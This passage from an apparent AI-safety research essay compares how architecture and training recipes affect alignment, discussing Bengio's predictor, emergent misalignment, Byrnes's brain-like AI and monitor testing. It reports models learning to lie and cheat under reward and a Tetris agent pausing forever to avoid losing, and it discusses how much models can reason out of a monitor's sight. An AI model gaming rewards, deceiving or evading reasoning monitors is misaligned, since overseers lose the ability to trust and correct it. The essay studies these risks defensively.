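The bound is only as convincing as the case that both quantities are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that a serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which random networks rarely make, and that training never rewards those errors. Mingard and colleagues' experiments give this some support because training small networks mostly found functions in proportion to their probability before training. But this relationship was weaker when some labels were wrong.

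Emergent misalignment is a more troubling precedent, because a little fine-tuning on bad medical advice made models misbehave on many unrelated questions. A trained network may therefore be able to make many coordinated errors through one shared change. Bengio could reply that those models had learned to imitate people, including malicious ones, and that labeling claims as claims is meant to prevent such imitation. Nobody can fully check that reply yet, because the 2026 paper specifies what the labeling must achieve but doesn't provide an algorithm for it.

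The guarantee also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of any agent built around the predictor. The last omission matters because the predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A program could use it to estimate the probability that each possible action would achieve a goal, then take the one most likely to succeed. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the next step is a version that acts but keeps similar guarantees, with one network both proposing actions and estimating their harm. Wiblin, the interviewer, cites critics who doubt that the approach would be so solid in practice and fear it will arrive too late.

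The safety component can only partly transfer to the rival paradigm. A company could fine-tune an existing language model into a predictor that checks the actions of the company's agents, which is Bengio's short-term plan. But it could not adopt the full objective for the agents themselves while still rewarding them for results in the world, because the objective excludes such rewards.

Three copies of one small transformer would make a good matched test. One would learn from ordinary text, another from the labeled text with the ordinary next-token objective, and the third from the labeled text with Bengio's objective. Researchers would compare their honesty at equal accuracy. If the second copy were as honest as the third, the labels would be responsible for any improvement over the first, and any company could use them. Bengio plans a similar demonstration, comparing honesty and capability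 in models of the same size.

### Byrnes's warning about brain-like systems

Byrnes expects the most powerful AI to resemble the brain, with a world model, a planner and a critic that learns which situations lead to reward. LeCun's design is broadly similar, but he considers such systems controllable, while Byrnes expects them to be ruthless by default. They disagree about whether anyone knows how to write the cost or reward function, not about the architecture.

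In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes traces the good behavior of language models to imitation. Pretraining on polite answers makes a model more likely to write them. By contrast, a person with no innate social drives who sees somebody stand in a line learns only that standing there leads to ice cream, and joins if the ice cream is worth it. Most people also feel some pull to fit in and follow norms, but Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would by default lack it. Such an AI would learn what people value without coming to value it, unless its reward function made kindness rewarding in itself. How to write such a function is an unsolved problem.

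Byrnes supports this with a partly invented example about the probability that a model writes a correct proof:

| Stage | Probability of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Random weights | $10^{-50}$ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 30% |

Pretraining raises the probability by a factor of $10^{47}$, or about 156 bits, and everything afterward adds about 8 bits. By this measure, imitation accounts for 95 percent of the improvement (Byrnes puts it at roughly 99 percent). But a few bits can matter a great deal for safety, since raising a model's rate of lying from 1 percent to 50 percent takes fewer than 6.

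Byrnes accepts that later training can do harm, and suspects that rewarding success on difficult tasks makes language models more willing to lie and cheat. The worry about brain-like AI is that all of its competence would come from reward, with no imitation to begin from. Byrnes's July 2026 post, *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, is again named for a way of learning and planning, not a kind of network.

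The safety advantage that Byrnes sees in language models therefore comes from how they are trained. An optimist could reply that developers would keep imitation as part of any new system. But Byrnes defines brain-like AI as involving no imitative learning, so his warning applies only if such a system turns out to be more capable than one that combines brain-like learning with imitation. Alignment experiments on today's models can't settle that prediction about capability.

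An experiment could still test whether reward produces more ruthless behavior than imitation when the network is the same. Byrnes mentions a program that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever. Researchers could train one transformer to imitate recordings of human players, a second as a Decision Transformer on the same recordings, and a third by trial and error. They would then compare how often each one paused to avoid losing when all three were equally skilled. Repeating this with a recurrent network would show whether architecture changes the result.

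The Decision Transformer would be the most interesting case, because it aims for a score but is trained only on human play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says the central limitation of this approach is trajectory stitching, which means combining the good parts of several mediocre games into a better one. A network that is bad at stitching would also be less likely to find a trick that no player had used, so part of its safety would come from being less capable.

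### When architecture decides which recipe a developer can afford

All three disputes are mainly about objectives, data and costs, which seems to favor the view that how a model is trained matters more than its architecture. But architecture also affects which training methods developers can afford.

A transformer can process every position of a training text together, layer by layer, whereas older recurrent networks had to process the text one token at a time. For a text of 4,000 tokens, that means a few dozen steps in sequence instead of thousands, which suits chips that do many calculations at once. This helped make pretraining on trillions of words practical. If Byrnes is right that chatbots are fairly well behaved because they imitate all this text, the transformer contributed indirectly to that behavior, even if a recurrent network with the same training would have behaved just as well.

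An experiment with a fixed recipe can't detect this effect, because it holds constant the very thing through which the architecture acts. Let $S(a, r)$ be the safety of architecture $a$ with recipe $r$ at a given level of capability. The result for a developer with budget $B$ is

$$V(a, B) = \max_{r \,:\, \text{cost}(a, r) \,\le\, B} S(a, r)$$

Suppose two architectures are equally safe whenever they are trained the same way. Extensive text pretraining costs $10 million on one and $200 million on the other, so a developer with $20 million can afford it only on the first. The second has to learn mostly from rewards in a cheap simulator, and may turn out much less safe as a result. The choice of architecture would then have affected safety by limiting which training the developer could afford, even though comparisons using the same training for both would show no effect of architecture.

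Chen and colleagues give a small example of such an influence. Among their reasons for replacing ordinary reinforcement learning with sequence prediction, they list the existing transformer tools, which are easy to scale and come with a large body of work on stable training. A convenient architecture thus made a different objective attractive. Olmo Hybrid may be an example of the opposite effect, since immature software raised the cost of reinforcement learning for the hybrids and Ai2 released them without it.

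This is the best reply to the recipe view, but it rests on history and a plausible mechanism, since nobody has measured how much of a chatbot's good behavior depends on affordable pretraining. It also applies less to the choices developers face now. Mamba and Gated DeltaNet can process training texts in parallel too, Olmo Hybrid trained at nearly the same speed as Olmo 3, and Falcon-Mamba learned from large amounts of web text. Large cost differences among these designs are more likely during reinforcement learning, when the model has to generate long texts.

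Cheaper training can also make alignment harder. A recurrent layer needs far less memory for long texts, so a company could run much longer episodes of trial and error for the same money. If rewarding long-term success erodes good behavior, as Byrnes suspects, these longer episodes could erode it further.

To measure the indirect effect, researchers could give two teams the same budget but different architectures and let each team choose its training recipe. They would then retrain both architectures with each recipe, regardless of cost. A safety gap that appeared only in the first comparison would come from what each team could afford or from the teams' choices. Researchers would need several teams per architecture to distinguish these two explanations.

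### What alignment research carries over

A company that replaces its transformer with a hybrid but trains it the same way can reuse much more safety work than one that also abandons text pretraining. In amplified oversight, for instance, AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. Byrnes expects this to be of little use for brain-like AI because such AI would learn in a new way. A hybrid language model would still learn in the old way, so amplified oversight could still work on it.

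| Safety work | New architecture, same recipe | New objective and data too |
|---|---|---|
| Test requests and grading rules | Reuse, and add attacks designed for the new architecture | Reuse only where the system still takes requests in language |
| Safety examples and rewards | Use as a starting point, then retune | Redesign |
| Probes that read activations | Refit, and choose new thresholds | Check first that the system represents the concept at all |
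| Feature dictionaries and circuit maps | Rebuild | Rebuild |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Measure again how much the model can do silently | Possible only if the system writes its reasoning |
| Sandboxes and checks on actions | Mostly reuse | Reuse, but test against the system's new abilities |

The entries for a new architecture draw on experiments with SSMs, hybrids, mixtures of experts and diffusion models. The last column is more speculative, because nobody has finished building the kind of system that LeCun or Byrnes describes. Research on reward and cost functions would probably gain the most importance for such systems, because those functions would have to do some of what human text does now.

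A developer changing architecture should begin with a small pilot that keeps the old training recipe and trains each design with several random seeds. If safety falls in the pilot, the likely cause is the architecture or its fit with the recipe. If safety falls only after the developer has also changed the data and rewards, there will be many more possible causes.

Two architectures are most likely to perform similarly on the usual safety tests, so the developer should put more effort into testing harmful requests that are in unfamiliar languages or innocently worded, and safety rules that appear thousands of tokens before the request they apply to. The developer should also give attackers time to adapt to the new design and include harmless requests in every test.

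The developer should test monitors separately. For probes, it should check how many harmless requests the new threshold flags. For monitors that read the model's written reasoning, it should measure how hard a problem the new model can solve without writing out its reasoning, and how many planted cases of misbehavior the monitor catches.

The developer should run these tests with the software and numerical precision that customers will use, because software settings alone lowered Olmo Hybrid's scores. If the new architecture's lower costs lead the developer to extend reinforcement learning, it should run the tests again, because the pilot tested only the old training recipe.
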